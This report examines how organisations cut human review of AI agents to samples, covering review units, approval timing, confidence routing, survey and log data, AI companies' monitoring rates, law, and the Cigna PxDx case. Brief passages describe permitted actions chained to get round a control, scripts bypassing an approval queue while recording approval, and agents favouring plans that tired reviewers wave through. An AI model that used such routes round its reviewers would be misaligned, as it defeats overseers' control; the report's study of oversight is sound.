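# Cutting human review of AI agents from every action to a sample

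## What is reviewed, by whom and when

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting in other computer systems, for example by issuing a refund, editing a file or sending an email. Organisations that deploy agents usually begin by having a person check everything the agent does. This takes more staff time as the volume of work grows, so they start to cut back. Some check only a sample, some send people only the doubtful cases, and some have a second model do the checking. A taper is a planned reduction, over time, in the share of an agent's work that people check. People who build, buy and regulate agents disagree about how far a taper can safely go.

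There is no settled definition of an agent, as IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Building agents* lists instructions, guardrails and tools as the necessary parts, and excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define an agent as a system that works in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again. Tools matter to a reviewer because they let an agent's mistakes change something in the world without a person first believing them. The loop matters because one request can set off dozens of steps that no one wrote down beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from this that testing before launch cannot cover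 everything an agent may do, so people have to assess its work while it runs.

### Actions, cases and sessions

An imaginary online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy, pays the refund and replies, in perhaps ten steps. Each step is an action (engineers say "tool call"). The whole request, from complaint to settlement, is a case. A session is one unbroken stretch of work with the agent. It may not match a case, because a customer may request two refunds in one chat, or come back the next morning about the same refund.

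The coverage of a 2% sample depends on whether reviewers draw cases or actions. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 cases a day and takes 200,000 actions. If reviewers draw 2% of cases, they read 400 complete files. If they draw 2% of actions, they look at 4,000 actions spread over roughly 3,700 cases, and in nine out of ten of those cases they see only one action. Sampling actions gives wider coverage for some errors, but a refund can be wrong even though every step in it looks right. The payment may go to the right account in the right amount a month after the returns window closed, and a reviewer who sees only the payment cannot tell. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a security version of this problem, in which a sequence of individually permitted actions adds up to a way around a control.

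Sampling individual actions also favours long cases. With a 2% sample, reviewers see some part of a three-action case 6% of the time and some part of a fifty-action case 64% of the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) samples 998,481 tool calls and warns that work with many calls, such as repeated file edits, carries too much weight in the result. A retailer might want this, since long cases are often the complicated ones, but it can't then tell its auditors that people check 2% of refunds.

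Monitoring software lets customers choose the unit of review. LangChain, which sells tools for recording what agents do, lets them apply a sampling rate to single steps, to the full trace of one response or to a whole conversation. In its documentation, LangChain gives the example of sending 10% of traces or conversations to people for spot checks, and notes that a full conversation carries signals of quality that a single step does not. For most business questions the case is the sensible unit, and the sampling rate, *s*, is then the share of cases that go to human review.

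### Approval before, review after

Pre-action approval means that a person must approve an agent's action before it takes effect, and after-the-fact review means that a person checks it afterward. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how engineers build these systems, lists approval before execution and review after it among the common patterns. Its "post-execution review" also includes checks on work that the agent has finished but not yet committed. Checking a refund that is still in a pending folder is approval, because the refund has not reached anybody.

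Only approval before an action can prevent harm. A clerk who sees a $900 refund headed for the wrong account can stop it. If she sees it two days after the agent paid it, the money has gone, though the firm can still ask for it back, repair the instruction that caused the mistake, and count the error when it next decides how much to review. If a step is irreversible, the firm cannot undo it, and a checkpoint after it, as Jarmak observes, can only document the result. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that the US Congress's audit office writes for federal managers, gives priority to preventive controls.

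How much this matters depends on how many actions cannot be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, and gives an email to a customer as an example. One of its own models classified each call, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The figure is a poor guide for the retailer, whose agent pays out money and writes to a customer in almost every case.

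Approval adds delay as well as wages, because both the agent and the customer have to wait. The agent must stop while the question is pending. Jarmak points out that if it carries on, the refusal may arrive after later steps have built on the action. IMDA recommends that the system refuse by default when it cannot reach an approver. Review after the fact delays nobody, and staff can take the cases in any order. A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, which suits a programmer at a screen better than a refund desk.

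IMDA sets out four levels of human review. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though people may audit its work afterwards.

The timing of review affects the headline automation rate, which is the share of cases completed without human involvement. If people approve 2% of refunds in advance, the retailer's automation rate is 98%. If they review the same 2% a day later, the rate is 100% because the agent finished every case alone, even though people checked just as many refunds.

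### From 200 cases a day to 20,000

The retailer's agent handles 200 cases a day at first. Each review takes two minutes, so checking every case takes 400 minutes, a little under seven hours. When the volume grows to 20,000 cases a day, full review takes 40,000 minutes, or about 667 staff hours a day. That would occupy about 83 people for eight hours each. The firm's team can do 400 reviews a day, and the firm does not enlarge it.

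| Cases a day | Staff hours to review all of them | Share the team can review at two minutes each | Time per case if the team opens every one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.7 | 100% | 4 minutes |
| 400 | 13.3 | 100% | 2 minutes |
| 2,000 | 66.7 | 20% | 24 seconds |
| 20,000 | 666.7 | 2% | 2.4 seconds |

Once the volume *N* passes 400, *s* = 400/*N*, so a firm can drift to 2% without having planned a taper. The last column shows another way to drift. The firm keeps its rule that a person approves everything, but the same team now approves 20,000 refunds in the same hours, which leaves 2.4 seconds for each. The review rate is still officially 100%, but the team is rubber-stamping, which means approving refunds without examining them.

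IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, which is a judgement about cost. If a clerk needs ten minutes to settle a refund by hand and two minutes to review one settled by an agent, reviewing every refund takes a fifth of the labour of settling them all by hand, and a firm could choose to pay for that. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in advance. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less urgent ones or add reviewers.

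### Choosing the 400

Random sampling gives every case the same chance of review, so it doesn't require knowing in advance what goes wrong. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, a practitioner's guide from hamel.dev, recommends including some random cases in every batch because they can reveal failures that the existing warning signs don't describe. The drawback is that when errors are rare, most reviews find nothing. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, about 396 of the day's 400 reviews will find no error.

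Confidence-based routing spends the reviews where a mistake is likeliest. The agent, or a model that scores its work, attaches a number to each case, and cases on the wrong side of an escalation threshold go to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fuller rule, under which the agent escalates if

*p* < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds *B*,

where *p* is the estimated probability of success, τ is the confidence threshold and *B* is the amount the agent may spend on its own. The conditions on irreversibility and cost apply however high *p* is. A lot then depends on what goes on the irreversible list. IMDA includes making payments among its examples of irreversible actions, and a retailer that copied the list would send all 20,000 refunds to people. The condition on *p* depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual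 frequency of being right: of the cases that score 90%, about nine in ten should turn out correct.

In automated review, a second model or classifier allows, blocks or escalates each of the agent's actions. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes an example in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose Auto-review feature hands some final approvals to a separate reviewer agent. Software can read all 20,000 cases, but most evaluations require a paid call to a model. For that reason Splunk, a monitoring vendor, expects its customers to cut automated evaluation as well, from every trace during development to a small sample in production. People also have to check the false alarms. Jarmak advises turning every percentage into an expected number of cases, and at the retailer a 1% false-alarm rate would send the team roughly 200 valid refunds a day, half its capacity.

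One deployment can use all three methods. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey with 20 detailed case studies, describes two deployments that do this, one of them in insurance claims. A model scores its confidence in each response, experts review the low-scoring responses, and people also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. At the retailer, a model might score every case, and staff might review the 300 least certain plus 100 drawn at random from the remaining 19,700. Staff would still review 2% of cases overall but only about 0.5% of the high-scoring ones, and any estimate of the agent's error rate has to account for the difference.

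### Never shown, or shown and missed

An error can survive review because no one sees the case or because a reviewer sees it and misses the error. Suppose 1% of the retailer's refunds are wrong, or 200 a day. A random 2% sample includes about four of them. If the detection rate, written *c*, is one half, the reviewer catches about two and misses about two. No one reviews the remaining 196 or so.

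*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, still overlooked small errors that had large effects. Reviewers can miss more errors when they are tired or when errors are rare.

Errors can also go unseen under a policy of full review. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions her agent was not permitted to make alone, but an audit then found that some scripts let actions through when a required component was missing. The system could report that approval existed while actions bypassed the human reviewer.

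When a reviewer misses an error, the case is recorded as approved and the firm counts it as good. This may be worse than an unseen error, which leaves no review record. Hiring more reviewers reduces the number of unseen errors but doesn't fix inattentive reviewing. Giving the same team more cases to review risks replacing unseen errors with missed ones.

### Four policies and four questions

Some people would still have a person approve every consequential action, with the support for reviewers that Mitchell and colleagues call for. Others would reduce the sample in steps, and only as the agent's record of good work grows. A third policy is to send people only the doubtful cases. A fourth is to have a second model check every action and send people those it cannot settle.

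People who hold these views disagree on four questions of fact. How many errors do reviewers catch when errors are rare? Do planted errors (known mistakes that managers slip into the queue) keep reviewers attentive, or only measure how inattentive they have become? What can a sample of a few per cent show about the cases that nobody read? And do targets for the automation rate push review below the level that the evidence can justify?

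## How far organisations have already cut review

Deployed agents range from those that stop for a person every few steps to those whose work almost nobody reads. Most of the evidence on where organisations fall in that range comes from surveys of people about their own employers and from the logs of companies that sell agents. Hardly any of it gives the sampling rate, *s*, so most of the figures have to be converted into estimates of *s*.

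### Short runs and frequent checks

*Measuring Agents in Production* draws on 86 survey responses about agents in production or in pilot, out of 306 collected between July and October 2025. Every question was optional. Of the 60 people who answered a question on autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five. Only 31 people answered the question on evaluation. Of these, 74% said that people judge the agent's output, and 52% said that a model does.

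The 74% means only that about 23 of the 31 respondents use human evaluation at all, because they could tick several methods. The paper's abstract, however, describes it as the share that "depend primarily on human evaluation". The figure also combines checks before launch with checks on live work, so a team whose experts marked a test set only once, before launch, could have ticked the same box as a team that reads every answer.

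A limit on steps also doesn't ensure that a person reviews an action before it takes effect. The retailer's agent settles a refund in about ten steps, so it could stay within a ten-step limit and still pay every refund before anyone looked. The point at which a person steps in matters more, and the paper's 20 interviews are more useful on that. One team's agent recommends fixes for system failures, and engineers carry them out. Another team's agent can write bug reports but cannot change the live system. Agents that face customers often need a person's approval at critical steps. This builds pre-action approval into the product, and the researchers think it may last as a deliberate design rather than just a stage that teams pass through.

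The paper does not name the two teams that add a random sample to their confidence-based routing, and it describes their sampling rate only as "some percentages". The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents, and they warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

Surveys of managers show similar caution. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or to work outside the core of the business (Fortune, 2025). Two technology vendors, Workato and Amazon Web Services, sponsored the survey.

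People still verify 69% of the decisions that agents make, according to a survey reported by the trade publication APMdigest, a figure that comes closer to a general review rate. It is hard to interpret because only 47% of the organisations surveyed listed human review of agents' outputs as a validation method. Both figures could be true if the organisations that review outputs also account for most of the decisions, but it seems at least as likely that respondents used "verify" loosely.

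### Programmers and the permission prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command, but they could switch on full auto-approval to let it work without asking. In February 2026 Anthropic reported, based on logs rather than self-reports, that users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 previous sessions, the share was over 40%.

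Over roughly the same range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns for new users to about 9% for experienced ones. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

Automatic approvals and interruptions can both rise because interrupting an agent partly replaces refusing its commands at a prompt. A programmer who dislikes a command usually refuses it when prompted, but with prompts off she has to interrupt the agent, so some of her objections will be logged as interruptions instead of refusals. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and that they aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

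The logs support the first half of that claim better than the second. One of Anthropic's models sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% came when users already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate therefore doesn't distinguish impatient users from vigilant ones. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more steering. They didn't interrupt in about 91% of their turns, which could mean that they watched and were satisfied or that they weren't watching.

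The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to turn off prompts from the start. Some of the rise from 20% to 40% is therefore probably due to differences between users rather than individual users changing their behaviour.

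Outside Claude Code, Anthropic looked at agents that other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these agents' tool calls. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where an agent has the most chances to go wrong. Anthropic calls these estimates upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic can't see what its customers check afterwards, so the figures are not upper bounds on later review.

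By June 2026 many programmers had stopped approving commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. The shell is the text interface through which a program can do almost anything on a computer. A rule can cover as little as listing the files in a folder, but most seem to be broad. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs any code the agent supplies. If those are percentages of all users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect waived approval. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

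A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. This is not a decline from February's 40%, because that figure covered only experienced users, while this one covers all users and counts only sessions that began in bypass mode.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change in its product, so it had a reason to make manual approval look ineffective. But they are counts of settings, which are harder to distort than survey answers. The product change matters more for the future of review than the numbers do. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have sent actions to an automated reviewer by default, and users who want to approve each action themselves have to opt in.

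Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its own Auto-review mode interrupts the user to ask for a decision at least once in about 7% of chats.

Anthropic names four companies that use the new mode by default. At two of them, people still review the code, but they check the finished work instead of each action. At Adobe, agents build and verify pages for the company's website, and engineers review the finished pull requests (packages of proposed changes). At Nuro, research agents work overnight and return their pull requests by morning. Gusto adopted the mode because engineers who were tired of prompts had begun to bypass the checks entirely. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic gives no sampling rate for any of the four companies and does not say how many of the finished pull requests engineers read carefully.

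### Changes that go live on automated tests alone

Organisations can also cut review of finished work. In the summer of 2026 VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked organisations whether they let an agent deploy changes to code or systems based on automated tests, without human review. Respondents could also say they were building toward this within twelve months.

Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share already allowing agents to make production changes, or planning to allow them, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, according to Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026). The August wave had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy such agents. The July wave covered 108 enterprises, according to a summary by Renascence. For the June wave, which had 157 respondents, VentureBeat's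 *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put the combined share at two-thirds. VentureBeat's *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* splits that figure into those who already allow such changes and those who plan to.

| Wave (2026) | Who the percentages cover | Already allow | Building toward it | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Apparently all 157 | 34% | 33% | 67% |
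| July | Agent-deploying organisations, out of 108 | – | – | 75% |
| August | Agent-deploying organisations, about 118 | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| August | All 140 | 27% | 20% | 47% |

Each wave surveyed a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer, so the samples weren't random and didn't track the same organisations from one month to the next. Had they been random, chance alone would seldom have produced a gap as large as the one between July and August.

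The share of respondents willing to do without human review fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Plumb raises a possible complication: people with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. Their larger share should have raised the August figure, because in both months they were more willing than respondents as a whole to do without review (88% in July and 61% in August). Other differences between the July and August respondents may have lowered it.

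Comparing June with August is more informative because the answers for those months can be split into current practice and plans. Among all respondents, the share that already allowed unreviewed changes fell from 34% to 27%, a drop small enough to be chance in samples of this size. The share planning to allow them fell from 33% to 20%, so most of the fall was in plans. That is plausible, since a firm can drop a plan within a week. It is much less plausible that firms across the market became more willing to skip review between June and July and then less willing by August. A series that moves from 67% to 75% to 56% in two months probably depends a good deal on who happened to reply. The steadier finding is that roughly three in ten of these organisations already let some changes go live without human review, and in August those were specific, low-risk changes.

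Organisations have cut human review without much faith in the automated evaluation replacing it. Only 5% of the June respondents fully trusted automated evaluation. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release reported that at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer during the previous year. Also in August, 42% of respondents at organisations that deploy agents expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July, a rise Plumb doesn't claim to be able to explain.

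### Inside the AI companies

The lowest review shares are at companies that build the models and also use agents for their own research and engineering. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) pieced the numbers together from what these companies have published. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety and wants governments to require this kind of disclosure.

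Pistillo and colleagues interpret Anthropic's reports to mean that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and that people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week, of which people read between one in a million and one in two million. A retailer with 20,000 refunds a day would match that rate by reviewing one refund every 50 to 100 days. Pistillo and colleagues also infer that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents were sent for review.

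These fractions count dedicated safety review, but not the many other times people look at an agent's work. For example, engineers often read the code they ask an agent to write. The claim by Pistillo and colleagues that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less is therefore too broad. It holds for dedicated review of monitored transcripts on the one internal platform that Anthropic uses most.

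Software filters and summarises the flagged cases before a person sees any, so the 50 transcripts people read are the ones it ranks as most worrying, not a random sample. This is a sensible way to choose them, but the results can't be used to estimate how common problems are in the millions of transcripts that no monitor flagged. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human-review steps.

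The numbers also don't show that anyone decided to cut review to this level. As at the retailer, the share reviewed falls without any decision when the number of agents grows and the review team stays the same size.

People can respond quickly even when they review only a tiny share of what agents do, at least when a monitor picks out the right case. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. Shutting the run down still took two and a half hours.

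Much less is known about how many errors have been missed because of these cuts. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) looked at AI companies' research and found little data on how often mistakes introduced by AI get past human reviewers. They propose that companies review past work to measure how well their oversight performed, and they rate this as the most laborious of their proposed oversight measures.

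## The case for a person approving every consequential action

People who defend pre-action approval usually want a person to approve only the actions that could do serious harm, not all ten or so steps of each of the retailer's 20,000 daily refunds. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe three tiers: software may carry out low-risk actions alone, a person must confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence in view, and high-risk ones need independent verification. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to specify what an agent may do without approval, so that reviewers keep their attention for decisions that need human judgement. A person still has to review every consequential action, not just a sample, before it takes effect.

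### Why every one, and why beforehand

The argument is simplest for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of its refunds wrong, a reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, and each error costs the firm an amount *L* that it can never get back. Approval then saves, on average,

*p* × *c* × *L*

for each refund that a person checks. If 1% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, approving a $900 refund saves $4.50. Two minutes of a clerk's time might cost $1, so the check is worth making. Approving a $40 refund saves 20 cents and isn't worth it. The break-even loss is $200. If the firm can usually recover nine-tenths of a misdirected payment, *L* for the $900 refund falls to $90 and approval no longer pays for itself there either.

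Some losses have no agreed price. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that delete files, leak private data or make unauthorised financial transactions, and a hospital that has disclosed a patient's records can't make them private again. But an opponent of universal approval can use the same formula. If the agent improves until only one refund in a thousand is wrong, the break-even loss rises to $2,000, and having a person approve most refunds wastes money. A defender can reply that the firm estimated *p* from ordinary cases, while disasters may come from unusual ones. That reply is reasonable for a new agent but gets weaker as the firm sees more unusual cases.

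An organisation also learns what its agent does by reviewing every action. When the retailer had 200 cases a day, its clerks would have read 12,000 in 60 working days. A fault affecting one case in a thousand would have come up about twelve times, often enough for clerks to spot a pattern even if they missed half of them. A 2% sample over the same period would contain 240 cases and most likely no example of the fault. This is a good reason to begin with full review, and to return to it when the firm changes the model or its instructions. It does little to justify full review indefinitely, because by the third month the clerks are mostly reading kinds of cases they have already seen.

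One argument for human approval is that an organisation that refuses someone a loan, a job or a medical payment owes that person a decision by somebody who has looked at their circumstances, however accurate its decisions are on average. A sample can show a lender that its agent is right 99% of the time, but that doesn't help an applicant in the other 1%. Critics can reply that if the agent makes fewer mistakes than a clerk, insisting on the clerk means that more people get wrong decisions. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, answers that where errors do severe harm, the absolute number of failures matters, and that number rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. This answer applies to a firm that uses accuracy to justify expansion, but not to one that gives the same caseload to a more accurate agent. In that case, defenders of human approval have to argue that people are entitled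 to a human decision even if human decisions are somewhat less accurate.

Finally, someone must answer for the outcome. An agent can't pay damages or lose a licence, so accountability stays with a person or a firm. Naito argues that a person who approves work because an unchecked verifier passed it is certifying something that nobody has reviewed. He also uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. A clerk with 2.4 seconds per refund is in that position. So the accountability argument supports approval only where the approver has time to examine a case and the power to refuse it. It also doesn't strictly require a person to approve each action. A head of lending can answer for loans she never saw, and a manager could likewise answer for the sampling rate she chose. Kasneci and Kasneci ask for a named person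 responsible for the whole deployed system, which is compatible with either reviewing every action or reviewing a sample.

### Reviewers who lose the ability to review

All four arguments assume that reviewers can do the job. Mitchell and colleagues, who summarize their view as "oversight degrades the overseer", think reviewers often can't, and they blame the products and workplaces around them.

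In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. The user of an AI agent also has to supervise it while pursuing her own task. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them, and in an order that suits its own processing. After many routine approvals she falls back on quick, habitual judgement, and people don't easily switch from that to careful analysis in the middle of a task. Over months she does less of the underlying work herself and forgets how to tell good work from bad.

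Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Developers use approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents. A tired reviewer approves confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, so training favours such plans, even if nobody intends it, and they are harder to scrutinise. This loop is a hypothesis, which they call "potential". Much of their other evidence comes from related activities, including aviation and a brain-recording study of people who wrote essays with a language model. That evidence makes the decline plausible but doesn't measure how fast a refund clerk's judgement would deteriorate.

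If bad design causes the problem, removing human reviewers is the wrong solution. Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to the job. The software could have a reviewer record her own decision before it shows her the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't anchor hers. It could stop the agent before a consequential step and offer alternatives instead of a yes-or-no prompt. It could also group related actions so that she judges a complete piece of work. The employer would enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks and split long shifts of high-stakes review among several people. Reviewers would regularly do the work without AI. No one would review output they stood to benefit from, and managers would drop productivity targets that reward quick approval.

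These measures take time. The retailer's team has 800 minutes of review time a day. If the clerks spend a fifth of it settling refunds by hand, at ten minutes each, they settle 16 refunds and review 80 fewer. If a clerk had to decide each case before seeing the agent's answer, each review would probably take closer to ten minutes than the usual two. A firm has time to do that for a few dozen decisions a day, so supporting reviewers properly makes it more important to be strict about which actions count as consequential.

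Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to approve steps in a plan that is already running. They partly accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface relieves the fatigue of a long session or gives a reviewer expertise she lacks. They also admit that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that tracking reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

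Their diagnosis doesn't establish how much of the decline good design can prevent. They describe fatigue as physiologically inevitable, and they draw their remedies from other research rather than from an experiment testing whether the full set helps reviewers of agents catch more errors. Their programme could restore much of reviewers' lost attention if most inattention comes from prompts that nobody could sensibly answer, but better prompts will help less if the main cause is looking for rare mistakes hour after hour. The detection rates discussed later in this report bear on which is true.

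### The right to a human decision

European law makes the individual's claim a right in some cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This can cover a refused loan but almost certainly not a refused $40 refund, so most of what the retailer's agent does falls outside the article.

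The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A lender can therefore either involve a human reviewer in every decision or rely on an exception and provide a reviewer on request. Sampling alone does neither. If staff review 2% of loan refusals before they go out, the other 98% are still solely automated. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities also requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, so token involvement does not count.

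In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A firm therefore can't assume that putting a person at the end of the process exempts the earlier, automated step from the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of circumstances in which organisations may automate such decisions, which would make the exceptions easier to use.

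Britain has already relaxed its version, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced with new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in effect since February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. But the Act is more explicit than the EU text about what counts as a human decision. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act sets no minimum time for a review, though ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

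Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues summarize it as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, override or reverse them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

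Article 14 doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One stated reason for the delay is to give companies time to get the technical standards and guidelines they need to comply.

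California comes closest to requiring human approval of every case. Its Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment, but insurers may still let software approve claims. This is close to the policy that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend, with the legislature deciding which action is dangerous.

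### Where regulators accept a sample

Other regulators have long accepted sampling for work that also matters. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, requires a senior employee to approve most material meant for more than 25 retail investors before the firm uses it. For letters and emails to fewer investors, its supervision rule lets firms choose what to review according to risk, and its guidance lets them read a reasonable percentage at random but doesn't set the figure. The rule still requires a record of who reviewed what, and FINRA says merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it.

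Federal laboratory regulations in the United States require a second examination of at least 10% of the cervical smears that screeners have judged negative. The sample must include random cases and some from women at higher risk, and the laboratory must finish the second examination before it reports those results. So a regulator can require review of only a sample and still require that the review come first. The same regulations limit a screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which allows an average of nearly five minutes a slide.

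These rules are weaker precedents for sampling an agent's work than they look. The regulators could accept a sample partly because someone competent had already handled each case and could be held to account for it. A trained person has read every smear before 10% of them get a second human reading, and a broker who writes an email knows the client and can lose his registration over what he wrote. When the retailer reviews 2% of its refunds, no person has seen the other 98%. Someone who favours sampling can correctly reply that, statistically, a second reader finds errors in the same way whoever made them, but the regulators were not relying on the second reader alone.

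### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-documented dispute over approval in name only involves software older than today's AI agents. Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the treatment on a bill with the diagnosis. The software pays the claim if the pair is on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, and otherwise sends it to one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, for denial. On paper, this is the arrangement that defenders of approval want, because software handles the harmless decisions and a doctor is responsible for each harmful one.

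In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials took about 100 hours in total, and would have taken 10,000 hours at two minutes each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that time. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one recalled that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system as cheaper than manual review and as a way to refuse unneeded care.

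According to the documents, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. It added the test after estimating that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a denial.

ProPublica didn't report how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. It followed one patient, Nick van Terheyden, after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that his doctor had ordered and that confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which only a test could have shown. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. In one document, Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. The plaintiffs who later sued said roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims, according to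 InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. At either rate, so few patients appeal that a low number of appeals can't show that the denials were sound.

Cigna (2023) replied that July that the process used simple software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the review took place after treatment, so it denied nobody care, and that doctors in its network were not supposed to bill patients for the refused amount. In a longer rebuttal, Cigna said that it paid 94% of these claims automatically and that the denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. It also said that medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna said a physician reviewed these claims individually,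 with no more than 50 sent at a time.

Much of this reply is compatible with the report. If denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, 300,000 denials would imply about five million claims in two months, nearly all paid immediately. A doctor who spent a minute on a batch of 50 would also average 1.2 seconds a claim. The main dispute is whether the doctor did anything in that minute that could have changed a result. Cigna's best argument is that matching two codes takes no clinical judgement, so there was nothing for a doctor to add. But the letter to van Terheyden said his test was not "medically necessary", which is a clinical conclusion.

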